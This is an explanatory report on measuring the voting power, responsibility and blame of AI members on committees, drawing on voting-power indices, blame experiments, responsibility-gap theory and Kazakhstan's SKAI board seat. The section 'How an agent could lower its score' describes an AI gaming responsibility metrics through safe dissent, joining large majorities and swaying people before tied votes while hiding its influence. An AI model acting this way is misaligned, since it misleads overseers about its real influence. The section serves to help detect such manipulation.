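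Some of the models that Kohli tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the problem persists in better models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and find even stronger dependence among the most accurate models they evaluated. Human committees can be just as uniform. Using a similar calculation, Kaniovski and Leech found that the groups of nine justices they studied were equivalent to between 1.48 and 2.21 independent voters. That calculation uses correlations between votes, not errors, so it does not show that the justices made the same mistakes.

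Shared errors lower each member's degree of responsibility. In a committee of nine that decides by majority, a unanimous mistake gives each member a degree of 1/5, the lowest possible for a member who voted for it. If the members are nine models from different developers, no single developer could have corrected all their votes, as one could with two copies of the same model. But the organisation that chose the panel could have chosen a different one, so it makes more sense to assess that choice than to look for a responsible model.

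### How an agent could lower its score

Retraining whichever AI member has the highest average degree of responsibility could favour models that have learned to keep their scores low without making better decisions.

An AI can lower its degree of responsibility by joining large majorities. If it supports only proposals that all four people already support, its degree for each approval is 1/3, compared with 1 if it is the third supporter of an equally harmful proposal. The AI could also lower its degree by persuading more people to vote with it, even though this increases its influence.

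Dissenting when it makes no difference to the result lowers the score further. In the record of 100 decisions, an AI that switched from always joining the majority to always opposing it would reduce its average degree from 0.52 to 0.20, without changing the result in any of the 80 decisions where the people had a clear majority. The people's average degree would rise from 0.38 to 0.58, although they had voted as before. An AI that votes last would know when its dissent would not change the result. Simultaneous voting would make this harder, but an AI might still be able to predict the others' votes.

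Safe dissent does not lower the share of decisions in which the AI's vote was critical, because the AI cannot change that share by voting differently. But the AI can lower it by using advice to influence the outcome. Suppose the AI persuades one person to support its view before each of the 20 tied votes. The people now split 3–1 in its favor, so the AI's vote is never critical. If it joins the majority every time, its average degree falls from 0.52 to 0.42. If it votes against the majority every time, its degree is 0 for all 100 decisions, although its advice settled 20 of them. The causal influence measure would detect this influence, but only with evidence about how the AI's advice affected the people's votes.

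The organisation could also lower the scores by adding copies of the AI. If one AI can approve a payment by itself and does so, its degree of responsibility is 1. If ten copies each have the same authority and all approve the payment, each copy's degree is 1/10.

*AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of authority in systems of AI agents, proposes a measure that avoids this dilution. The measure finds the smallest groups that can authorise an action, divides authority equally within each group, and gives each agent the largest share it has in any of them. All ten copies would get 1, because each can approve the payment alone. The measure shows what an agent could do, not how often the agent does it, so it would help to limit an AI's authority in advance but could not identify who approved a particular payment.

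Reporting several figures together would make manipulation easier to notice. An AI would deserve a closer look if its degree of responsibility were near 0 but people often changed their votes after its advice. The scores alone still could not show that an AI was trying to avoid responsibility, because safe dissent and honest opposition can produce identical voting records.

### What a committee has to record

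The measures need different records:

| Measure | What the committee has to record |
|---|---|
| Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik | The voting rule and the eligible members, with their weights |
| How often the AI's vote was critical, and its degree of responsibility | The rule in force, the numbers voting yes and no, and the AI's own vote |
| Degree of blame | What the AI predicted before voting, and what it or its deployer should have known |
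| Responsibility of a model with several seats | The votes of all its seats, the model version, and each seat's instructions and inputs |
| Causal influence | The order of voting, any advice given, and evidence of how votes responded to it |

When every member has one vote, the AI's degree of responsibility can be calculated from the totals and the AI's own vote. The totals alone are not enough, because if a proposal passed 3–2, the AI could have been one of the three supporters, with a degree of 1, or one of the two opponents, with a degree of 0. If members have different weights, the committee has to record each member's vote.

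The voting record also has to show who took part. Kaniovski and Leech found 228 different combinations of justices in the Supreme Court's records and used only the most frequent one from each of three eras, so that the votes they compared within each era came from the same nine people. A committee that often replaces its AI model would have a similar problem, because votes by the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

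Bovens and Beisbart's causal influence measure requires evidence beyond even a complete voting record. It must include evidence of how votes influence one another, such as provisional votes taken before the AI gives its advice.

A short record is weak evidence of how often the AI's vote is critical. If it was critical in two of ten decisions, the rate is again 20%, but a rate that low would occur about a fifth of the time even if the people voted by flipping coins. Rejected proposals belong in the record too, because the AI may have helped to block them.

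A committee that votes in secret could still publish how many people voted each way and how the AI voted. If three people and the AI voted in favour and one person voted against, these counts are enough to calculate that the AI's degree of responsibility is 1/2. They do not identify the person who voted against, but a unanimous vote would reveal how everyone voted.

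## How people assign blame in group decisions, with and without machines

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the AI on the hypothetical five-member committee is three times as responsible for a 3–2 decision as for a 5–0 decision. People who hear about a committee's decision may blame its members quite differently. Psychologists have studied how people assign blame by asking them to rate the members of teams and committees, and economists have studied it by letting people punish voters at their own expense. Few of these experiments involve machines, but they test ideas that the measures rely on.

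### Rating the members of a team

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) asked 40 people to rate how responsible one game show contestant, A, was for the result of A's team. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams won if anyone succeeded, some won only if everyone did, and others had mixed rules.

In one type of team, A, B and at least one of C and D had to succeed for the team to win. A failed every time, so the team always lost. The average rating was 48 out of 100 when two other results would have had to change before A's failure became critical, 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A's failure was already critical. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for these four cases are 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1, so the ratings rise in the same order but less steeply.

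Degrees of responsibility predicted blame less accurately when the teams had different rules. When everyone failed, participants blamed A more in a team where all four had to succeed than in a team where one success was enough. Yet A's failure was critical only in the second team, where A's success alone would have won the game.

Lagnado and colleagues concluded that people consider how important a contribution seemed before anyone acted, as well as how close it came to being critical. In their simplest model of importance, a contestant whose success is necessary scores 1, and contestants who can substitute for one another divide a score of 1 between them. The table shows how closely several models matched the average ratings of A's responsibility:

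| Model | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility and importance beforehand, combined | 0.90 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.77 |
| Whether the contribution was critical | 0.74 |
| Importance beforehand | 0.67 |
| Chance of being critical, before anyone acts | 0.59 |

The second and third models are hard to tell apart because they made almost the same predictions for these teams. Individual cases give better evidence for partial credit. For example, a failure that was two changes away from being critical received a rating of 48, while someone who counted only critical contributions would have given it 0.

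The last model is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, if each contestant is as likely to succeed as to fail. It does badly because it treats a team that needs everyone to succeed exactly like a team that needs only one success. In a second model of importance, Lagnado and colleagues compare the chance of a good outcome with and without a member's contribution:

importance = 1 − P(good outcome without it) / P(good outcome with it)

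Suppose that passing a proposal is the good outcome and that the four people on the hypothetical committee flip coins. With a quota of three, the proposal passes with probability 11/16 if the AI votes yes and 5/16 if it votes no, so the AI's importance is 1 − 5/11, or about 0.55. Other quotas give:

| Votes needed | Penrose–Banzhaf | Importance of the AI's yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
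| 2 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.063 | 1 |

Coleman's power to prevent action also rises to 1 under unanimity, so it is the older measure closest to how people seem to judge importance in advance.

If the proposal is harmful, rejecting it is the good outcome, and the last column has to be read from the bottom up. A member's refusal is then most important when any member can approve the proposal alone. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, found this pattern in a game where players could take money at the risk of losing a bonus for the whole group. The 30 participants held a player who took money more responsible when one taker was enough to cancel the bonus. This result fits Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's emphasis on sufficient acts better than Felsenthal and Machover's emphasis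 on necessary ones.

### Rating the members of a committee

*Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, by Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, reports a closer test. Each of the 208 American participants saw 17 cases in which an imaginary committee of three or five Democrats and Republicans voted on a policy, and rated members' responsibility from 0 to 100. The 170 cases in the study differed in the quota, the members' parties, the party that supported the policy and the votes.

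Ratings again rose as a vote came closer to being critical, and they also rose when a vote was unusual. Participants held members more responsible for voting differently from most of the committee, and slightly more responsible for voting against their party's position. Closeness to being critical and importance beforehand together explained 33% of the variation in average ratings. Replacing importance with the two kinds of unusualness raised this to 54%, and a model with all of these factors and the outcome explained 62%.

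For the committee of four people and an AI, the full model roughly predicts that people would rate each yes voter about 21 points more responsible after a 3–2 approval than after a 5–0 approval. This assumes that people judge the AI like any other member. About 10 of those points come from the voter's degree of responsibility rising from 1/3 to 1, and about 11 come from the share of members who voted the same way falling from 100% to 60%.

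If this holds for AI members, an AI that nearly always approves loans might attract unusual blame for refusing one, even if its vote was no closer than usual to being critical. However, participants rated only members who had voted for the winning side, so the study could not test whether people also hold dissenters responsible.

### Paying to punish voters

*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) reports an experiment that used real money instead of ratings, which cost nothing to give. The participants, 144 students in Zurich, were in groups of six, in which three voters decided by majority how to divide 30 points. An equal split gave everyone five points, while an unequal split gave each voter nine and each of the three recipients one. The voters voted in turn, and everyone could see their votes. One recipient could then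 give up a point to take up to seven points from the voters, divided among them in any way.

The second vote for the unequal split decided the outcome by giving it a majority. When the unequal split won, recipients took an average of 2.12 points from the voter who cast that deciding vote and 1.72 from the first voter to support the split, a small but statistically significant difference. They took 0.86 points from a third supporter, whose vote came too late to matter, and 0.15 from voters who had chosen the equal split.

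After a 2–1 vote for the unequal split, both votes for it are critical and both voters have a degree of responsibility of 1, although only the later of the two cast the deciding vote. Singling out the later voter fits the story behind the Shapley–Shubik index, in which members join one at a time. Bartling and colleagues quote Shapley and Shubik's remark that "the member who voted last is given credit for having passed it".

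Some voters seem to have expected this punishment. Forty-three voters always chose the unequal split when they voted last and their vote decided the result. Nine of them voted for the equal split when they voted second, even though they could have decided the result then. They may have hoped that the last voter would secure the extra money and take the blame. Second voters who passed up the chance to decide ended with an average of 7.75 points, compared with 7.10 for those who took it.

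Casting the deciding vote was still a fairly weak predictor of punishment. On its own, it explained 12% of the variation in the points recipients took, while voting for the unequal split explained 24%. Recipients even punished people who voted for the unequal split and were outvoted. When only the first voter supported it, recipients took an average of 1.33 points from that voter. No measure of responsibility for outcomes could account for this, because recipients were also punishing the attempt.

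### What happened when the experiment was repeated

Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the game with 270 participants in Hamburg. She made two deliberate changes. First, one of the two splits was preselected on the voters' screens and counted as their vote if they did nothing. Second, voters were chosen by school grades in some sessions and at random in others. Participants also played six rounds and responded to actual votes, whereas the Zurich recipients had chosen punishments in advance for every possible sequence of votes.

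This time the first person to vote for the unequal split lost the most, an average of 2.30 points, compared with 1.82 for the deciding voter. The average punishments of the first, second and third voters in the two studies were:

| Votes in order | Bartling and colleagues | Kraus |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 | 1.33, 1.00, 0.87 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 | 2.00, 2.02, 0.09 |
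| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 | 2.67, 0.13, 2.01 |
| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 | 0.00, 2.64, 1.58 |

The replication did not reproduce the finding that the deciding voter loses the most points, although casting the deciding vote still mattered. In regressions that separate the different motives, voters lost 0.95 points more for casting the deciding vote than for voting for the same split too late to matter, compared with 1.21 points in the original data. Being the first on the winning side to choose the unequal split had a larger effect, at 1.44 points over such a late vote, whereas in the original data it had the smaller effect, at 0.81 points.

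In both studies, people punished supporters of the unequal split less when the majority was larger, although neither study emphasises this. They did so even though people in the two places disagreed about which of two critical voters deserved more punishment. On average across the figures in the table, each supporter lost about 2.0 points after a 2–1 vote in Zurich and 1.4 after a 3–0 vote. In Hamburg the losses were about 2.2 and 1.1. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 between the same two results. The Hamburg losses also halve, but this match is partly luck, because only about five of the 270 group decisions there were unanimous for the unequal split.

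The preselected option may explain part of the reversal. When the unequal split was preselected, first supporters lost 2.40 points and deciding voters lost 1.53. When the equal split was preselected, first supporters lost 2.25 and deciding voters lost 1.98, and the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps a deciding vote looks less deliberate if the voter only had to leave the screen alone. Every group had a preselected option, so the study cannot show what would have happened without one. The effect also largely disappeared once Kraus accounted for the other motives. Choosing voters by their grades made no significant difference, although participants thought it much less legitimate than choosing them at random.

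Another possible explanation is that selfish votes were rarer in Hamburg. The unequal split won 20% of the time there, compared with 67% in Zurich, so the first person to choose it may have seemed to be breaking a norm. That would fit the finding by Gerstenberg and colleagues that people hold voters more responsible for unusual votes.

An earlier paper, *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (Kraus, 2023), reports the same failure to replicate. It describes the same design and probably the same experiment, so it should not count as a second failed replication.

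A 2019 experiment at the University of Konstanz supports the original result. It used groups of five voters and five recipients, and the recipients again chose punishments in advance for every sequence of votes. On average, they punished the deciding voter most and gave the first supporter no extra punishment. Kraus treats this as a replication in larger groups. But individual recipients differed greatly. Some hardly punished anyone, some singled out the deciding voter, and others punished everyone who had chosen the unfair option.

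### Blaming the person who made the proposal

In these games, the researchers chose which options went to the vote. Caputo and Duch (2024), in *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, gave that choice to one of the three voters, the proposer. They added a third split, with seven points for each voter and three for each recipient, and the proposer picked two of the three splits for the vote.

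The worst agenda for the recipients paired the 9–1 split with the 7–3 split, which kept the equal split off the ballot. Recipients took an average of 1.29 points from proposers who chose this agenda and then voted for the fairer 7–3 split, compared with 0.31 from other members who voted the same way. When the equal split was on the ballot, being the proposer made no significant difference to how many points a member lost. Recipients therefore seem to have punished proposers for excluding the equal split rather than for having the power to set the agenda.

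Casting the deciding vote had no significant effect on punishment under any agenda. The 2,700 punishment decisions came from only 60 people, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. But Caputo and Duch got consistent results when they asked recipients to choose punishments in advance, as in Zurich, so that method alone cannot explain the difference from the original study. A proposer's choice may have given recipients a more obvious target.

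Caputo and Duch also describe earlier experiments by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson (2015), in which members with different numbers of votes voted simultaneously on one member's proposal. In two laboratory experiments and an online survey, people mainly blamed the proposer and the member with the most votes. They paid little attention to who had a veto, so blame did not closely follow formal power.

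These results suggest that people would blame an AI for a harmful draft even if it had no vote. The comparison is imperfect, because the human proposers also voted and stood to gain from an unequal split. An AI drafter might have nothing to gain, and recipients might then blame whoever asked it for the draft.

### Causing harm in a group

Group members may become more willing to cause harm if they expect less blame when their own choice seems not to matter. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with 252 people and live mice. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were healthy but surplus to laboratory needs, and would have been killed without the experiment.

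In one condition, 124 people each decided alone whether to accept €10 and have a mouse killed. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others had chosen. Anyone who agreed received €10, and if at least one person agreed, all eight of the group's mice died. Significantly more people agreed in groups than alone. Every group had at least one person who agreed, so all the groups' mice died.

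A member of such a group could save the mice only if the other seven all refused. If each of the others refused with probability 0.8, the chance that all seven would refuse was about 21%, and at 0.5 it was less than 1%. People who thought they were less likely to make a difference were more likely to agree to the killing. The researchers asked about these beliefs just after the decision, so some participants may have been making excuses for their choice. In a similar experiment about charity, uninvolved spectators predicted the participants' behaviour in much the same way as the participants themselves did, which makes that explanation less likely.

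The charity experiment offered people a choice between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer. More people again chose the money when deciding in groups than when deciding alone, and the difference grew with repetition. When members decided in turn, almost nobody chose the charity after learning that an earlier member had taken the money.

A committee that lets any one member approve a payment has the same structure. If the people on it expect an AI member to approve nearly everything, they might approve payments less carefully themselves, because they think refusing would change nothing. Falk and colleagues did not test groups that included a machine, so this is only a possibility.

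### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) tested whether having a machine as a partner changes how responsible people feel. Participants decided together with either another person or a machine how to divide money. The type of partner made no significant difference to how responsible they felt.

A more recent experiment on human oversight did find that people felt less responsible, but this was because they lacked choice. An AI system limited each participant to six, four, two or one possible actions. Those with one option felt less morally responsible if a crash occurred. They did not change how responsible they judged the AI and its developer to be, so the lost responsibility did not pass to anyone else. This fits measures like Chockler and Halpern's, which do not divide a fixed total, better than measures that give each party a share.

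Lagnado and Gerstenberg also studied judgements about simpler machines. They applied the rules of the game-show teams to devices whose components could work or fail, and asked 38 people how far a particular component had caused the device to pass or fail a test. The answers correlated at 0.95 with the judgements about human contestants. People may therefore reason in much the same way about what an AI on a committee caused. They may reason differently about blame, which few people would assign to a faulty component.

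None of these experiments varied whether an AI's vote was critical, so they cannot show whether people would blame an AI more for a 3–2 decision than for a 5–0 one. The voting study by Gerstenberg and colleagues could be adapted to test this by telling some participants that one of the five members was an AI. The best design would show everyone the same 5–0 approval and change only the quota. Each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 with a quota of three and 1 with a quota of five, but the AI's vote is equally unusual in both cases. If people judged the AI as they judge human members, raising the quota from three to five should raise its rating by about 10 points. Participants should also rate the human members and the organisation that appointed the AI, to show whether blame for the AI reduces the blame for them or adds to it.

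### From how people blame to how they should

Even a perfect account of how people assign blame would not settle how they ought to, partly because people disagree. When Lagnado and Gerstenberg analysed each participant separately, they found that some considered only how important a contribution was beforehand, some considered only how close it came to being critical, and many combined the two.

They suggest that these people may have different purposes. If four contestants all have to succeed, each knows in advance that failing will lose the game. A contestant who fails has no control over whether the other three succeed, so it seems unfair to blame that contestant more because they did. Yet the contestant's failure explains the loss much better if everyone else succeeded than if everyone failed. Someone judging conduct could therefore reasonably ignore the others' results, but someone explaining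 the loss would have to consider them. An experiment can show which of these two things people are doing, but it can't settle which they should do.

The same applies to the belief that someone else would have done the harm anyway. It made people more willing to have mice killed, which shows that it works as an excuse in practice. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it".

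## Which measure suits which accountability question

An organisation with an AI on one of its committees may need to work out how much power to give it, who must explain a particular decision, how to divide a penalty or compensation, and whether the AI's influence is growing. A measure that suits one of these questions can be useless for another.

### How much power to grant an AI

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure suits this question because it depends only on the membership and the voting rule, which the organisation chooses. Unlike the Shapley–Shubik index, it also changes when the hypothetical committee of four people and an AI raises its quota from three votes to four. If the rule would give the AI a veto, the organisation should also look at Coleman's power to prevent action.

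The main objection to using a voting power index is that it ignores advice, drafting and anything the organisation has learned from testing the model. A degree of responsibility cannot replace the index before the vote, because calculating one requires knowing how each member voted.

### Who must explain a decision

Any member who helped to bring about the result owes an explanation, so any degree of responsibility above zero is enough. After a 5–0 vote, all five members owe one, including the AI. The size of the degree still helps in deciding whom to ask first, because a member with a degree of 1 could have stopped the decision alone.

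The voting record leaves out anyone who shaped the decision without voting, such as an adviser or the author of the draft. An investigator should add these people to the list. The AI's explanation may be unreliable, because language models often seem to reach an answer before they write their reasons. The AI's deployer should be ready to explain its vote using test results and saved inputs.

### How to divide a penalty

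Braham and van Hees's index is the natural choice for dividing a loss among voters, because its shares add up to one. If a 4–1 decision causes a loss of $100,000, each of the four yes voters is responsible for $25,000. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, or $50,000, for a total of $200,000.

However, a member's share of causation can differ from their share of fault. A member who read the accounts carefully and one who never opened them are assigned the same $25,000 if both voted yes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) raises a similar objection to dividing blame by the Shapley value, since whoever contributes most to a joint task may get the most blame. Equal shares are a reasonable starting point when there is no evidence that one member was more careless than another.

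An AI also has no money. If nobody paid its share, the victim would recover only $75,000, and if the three people covered it, each would owe $33,333. It would be fairer to charge the AI's share to the organisation that gave it a seat.

### Whether the AI's influence is growing

Suppose the AI announces its view before each vote. Each of the four people independently follows it with some probability, and otherwise flips a coin. The last column below gives the probability that the outcome would be reversed if the AI had held and announced the opposite view:

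| Chance that each person follows the AI | Penrose–Banzhaf | AI's vote is critical | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.346 | 0.642 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0.898 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.049 | 0.993 |

As the people come to rely on the AI, only the causal influence measure shows its growing influence, rising towards 1. The AI's vote is critical less often because its followers give it large majorities, so an organisation that tracked only critical votes would conclude that the AI was losing influence. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure would not change.

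It is also the hardest measure to calculate, because it requires evidence of how people would have voted without the AI's advice. A rise is not necessarily bad, since people may be following the AI more because its advice has improved, so the organisation would have to check the quality of the advice separately.

Regular reviews would be a good time to do both. Samruk-Kazyna evaluates its board members every year and elects them for up to three years, with re-election subject to a satisfactory review. If the same rules apply to its AI member, SKAI, the fund could compare the directors' provisional and final votes at each review.

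### Whether responsibility requires a decisive vote

Some philosophers hold that people are causally responsible for an outcome only if they individually made a difference to it. Christopher Kutz named this the *individual difference principle*. It amounts to the but-for test, so under it an AI that joined a 5–0 vote for a harmful loan would not be responsible for the harm.

Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, rejects the principle for voting, using an example from Derek Parfit. A hundred people are trapped in a well that is filling with water. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to lift them out, and five jump on. None of the five makes a difference individually, but it would be odd to praise the rescuers if there were four and not if there were five. Nick instead uses the NESS test, under which each of the five is a cause of the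 rescue and each yes vote is a cause of the loan.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an election to a tug-of-war. Wikisum's *Goldman*, a set of student notes on his account, explains that votes for a candidate pull one way, votes against pull the other, and abstentions do not pull. The AI voted for the harmful loan, so it contributed to the approval even though the loan would have passed without its vote. It would have contributed less by abstaining.

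The best argument for requiring that a vote made a difference to the outcome is practical. If the purpose of accountability is to prevent the next harmful loan, an investigator should look for changes that would have prevented this one. Retraining the AI would not have prevented it, because the loan would still have passed 4–1.

But the same is true of every other member, so an investigator who considered members only one at a time would find nothing to change. Some multi-agent systems researchers define responsibility as causing an outcome, and others as having had a way to prevent it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) links the two under Halpern's revised definition of causation. It shows that a group whose acts caused an outcome could have prevented it if everyone outside the group had still acted as they did. In a 5–0 vote, the groups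 that caused the outcome are the ten possible trios of members, and the AI belongs to six of them.

The order of voting complicates the NESS test. If a decision takes effect as soon as the third member votes yes, the fourth and fifth votes come too late to be causes. Nick argues that late voters can still deserve blame, because they cannot be sure their votes won't matter, and because a larger majority may embolden the winner. An AI that votes last and can see the tally knows whether its vote matters, so it could be blamed only for enlarging the majority. To treat all members alike, the committee could count the votes together and announce the result only when everyone has voted. Goldman thinks elections already work this way by convention.

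It therefore seems right to demand an explanation for the AI's vote in a 5–0 decision, even though replacing the AI alone would not have changed the outcome for the borrower.

### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

A *responsibility void*, or responsibility gap, is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Some writers use "gap" for the narrower case in which a group is responsible but none of its members is. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) applies the idea to causation alone. A 5–0 vote leaves a causal gap of this kind under the but-for test, because no member could have changed the outcome by voting differently.

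Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold people responsible for an outcome if they meet three conditions. They must be agents who can act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Their acts must have helped cause the outcome, by the NESS test. They must also have had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Two friends who forget to agree on a meeting place and go to different places create a void, an outcome for which no one is responsible, because neither could have made a missed meeting less likely. A 5–0 vote does not create a void, because each person could have voted no.

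The AI may fail the first condition. As *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) points out, an AI that is not a moral agent cannot bear responsibility for its decisions, which often leaves a responsibility gap. On a committee, the number of AI seats and the quota determine whether there is a gap. With one AI and a quota of three, every approval needs votes from at least two people, each of whom helps to cause it and could have refused. With three AI seats, the AIs could approve a ruinous loan even if both people voted against it, and no member would be responsible.

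A veto can also create a void, because under unanimity a single AI could block an urgent payment that all four people support. To avoid both problems, an organisation should make sure its AI members cannot pass or block a proposal by themselves.

A void can also arise if everyone has a false but justified belief. Braham and van Hees think this is unlikely on committees because it requires peculiar conditions. A shared AI adviser could make it more likely. If the members had good reason to trust the AI, and it told them all that a loan was safe, they could all be wrong without being at fault. The investigator would then have to look at the developer and deployer.

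Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure without voids must be a dictatorship if everyone responsible is responsible for the same features of the outcome. The proof requires at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a single yes-or-no vote. In their example, a hiring committee ties between Ben and Alice, who both study social choice, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is then partly responsible for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for hiring a man but not for hiring a social choice theorist. Likewise, if an AI backed one foreign bidder and another won, the AI could be partly responsible for the choice of a foreign supplier. Braham and van Hees prefer such divided responsibility to voids.

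### Higher-order responsibility

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it could have guaranteed a better outcome whatever the others did. Its agents act in turn and know what earlier agents chose. Suppose factory A and then factory B decide whether to dump enough poison to kill the fish in a river. If A dumps its poison, neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live, because A could not control B and B acted too late. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible if it had killed them. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the fish's death, which Jiang and Naumov call *second-order responsibility*.

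The idea extends to third and higher orders. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once and the harm was avoidable, at least one of them has responsibility of some order up to *n*.

If the five members of the hypothetical committee vote yes in turn, the first three have third-order responsibility. If any of them had voted no, the loan would have failed or someone would have been responsible at a lower order. The last two have no responsibility of any order, because the result was settled before they voted.

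The AI's place in the voting order therefore matters. Suppose it votes last and breaks a 2–2 tie in favour of the loan. If the fourth person voted no, the AI is the only member responsible, because neither of the two people who supported the loan could have guaranteed its rejection when they voted. If the AI is not a moral agent, nobody is left to answer for the loan. When the AI votes first, at least one person has responsibility of some order for every approval. But voting first may also let the AI influence the others, so the organisation would close the accountability gap at the risk of giving the AI more power.

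Braham and van Hees's conditions avoid the problem more simply, since both people who supported the loan are responsible in either order. That seems closer to what most investigators would want. Jiang and Naumov's approach is more useful for thinking about the deployer. In another of their examples, nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair failed to assign a reviewer, so the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible person. An organisation that lets AI members decide something by themselves is in the same position.

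Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that some gaps in responsibility are unavoidable. They require that a party bear responsibility only if it helped cause the outcome, and only as far as it could foresee it. They also require that somebody bear more than a trivial share, and that the shares cover the whole outcome. In their model, no way of assigning responsibility to individual agents can meet all these conditions once the AIs are autonomous enough and people and AIs influence one another in a loop. A committee has such a loop if its AI responds to members' comments before a vote.

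The result is a bigger problem for dividing compensation than for Chockler and Halpern's measure, which does not divide a fixed total. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite joint and several liability as a precedent for holding several parties responsible together.

### Why a causal share is not yet blame

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) requires control, causation and knowledge for an AI to be responsible. An AI has enough control if its act resulted from its program running correctly, a much lower standard than Braham and van Hees's. The AI must also have caused the outcome and believed that it could have made the outcome less likely. Even if no alternative would have made the outcome less likely, the AI is responsible if it could have avoided helping to cause it.

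This last provision covers groups in which everyone expects the harm to happen anyway. If all ten marksmen in a firing squad are certain that the others will shoot, none believes that holding fire would save the prisoner. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would then be responsible. By the same reasoning, an AI that expects a loan to ruin the borrower should still vote no when it sees four yes votes.

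Beckers's degree of responsibility for an AI that votes yes is, in this case,

[P(harm | yes) − P(harm | no)] + *α* [P(causing harm | yes) − P(causing harm | no)]

where the probabilities are the AI's own and *α* is a weight the analyst chooses. If the AI is sure that the loan would cause ruin and expects the people to flip coins, the first term is 11/16 − 5/16 = 0.375, which is its Penrose–Banzhaf measure. The second is 0.6875*α*. If it has already seen four yes votes, the first term is 0 and the second is *α*. The final tally matters only if the AI knew it, or had reason to expect it, before voting.

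As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, an AI that was certain the loan was safe would escape responsibility. Qi and colleagues avoid this by judging an AI against what a responsible AI should know. They study systems that decide when they are confident and refer uncertain cases to a person. They first compare the chance of a wrong decision under this arrangement with the chance if people decided everything:

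max{0, P(error | AI and people) − P(error | people only)}

If the AI raises the error rate from 4% to 7%, the blameworthiness of deploying it is 0.03. The measure then reduces this figure if the AI saves money. That may suit essay grading, one of the paper's case studies, but saving money seems a poor excuse for a lending decision that ruins a borrower.

To assign responsibility for a particular error, Qi and colleagues ask whether people alone would have made it too. If so, and the AI had referred the case, the person who decided is responsible. In all other cases, the AI shares responsibility with whoever designed the system for referring cases. This includes errors that people would have made anyway, if the AI did not refer the case, so they do not require a decisive act either. They assume that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help.

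Beckers's definition is better for assessing what the AI did with the information it had, while Qi and colleagues' framework also covers the people who decided when the AI could act alone. Neither fully accounts for blame. Beckers treats responsibility as coming before blame, which also depends on how harmful the outcome was, what the alternatives were and what their drawbacks were.

### Who answers for an AI's vote

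Kazakhstan's company law is the clearest legal test so far, because SKAI has a formal vote even though the law allows only individuals to be directors. Ospanov adds that an AI has no legal capacity or liability of its own. People have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation and sign its ballots, and any of these acts might count as delegation. Singapore's guidance on AI agents, as Tibebu and Shemtaga describe it, recommends making people meaningfully accountable, but this is a general principle, not a rule about directors.

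Under Article 58 of the Kazakh statute, a director who was absent or voted against an irregular decision can challenge it in court. A shareholder can do so if the decision infringes the shareholder's or the company's rights or interests. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI, so a challenge seems more likely to come from a director. Ospanov advises investors to get written assurances of compensation if a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's participation.

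Investors can take some reassurance from the voting arithmetic. If all eight members vote and a tie counts as a rejection, an approval needs five votes, so at least four of the seven human directors, a majority, must support it. When SKAI votes with the majority in a 5–3 approval, its vote is critical because switching it would produce a tie, but if SKAI were removed from the board, the proposal would still pass 4–3. A court could still object to the procedure, and the arithmetic may change if some directors are absent or the chair can break ties.

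Some jurisdictions, including Kazakhstan's Astana International Financial Centre, allow companies to be directors. In principle, a company there could hold a board seat and use an AI to decide its votes. The company could at least be sued and pay compensation, though a victim would recover little from a company with no assets.

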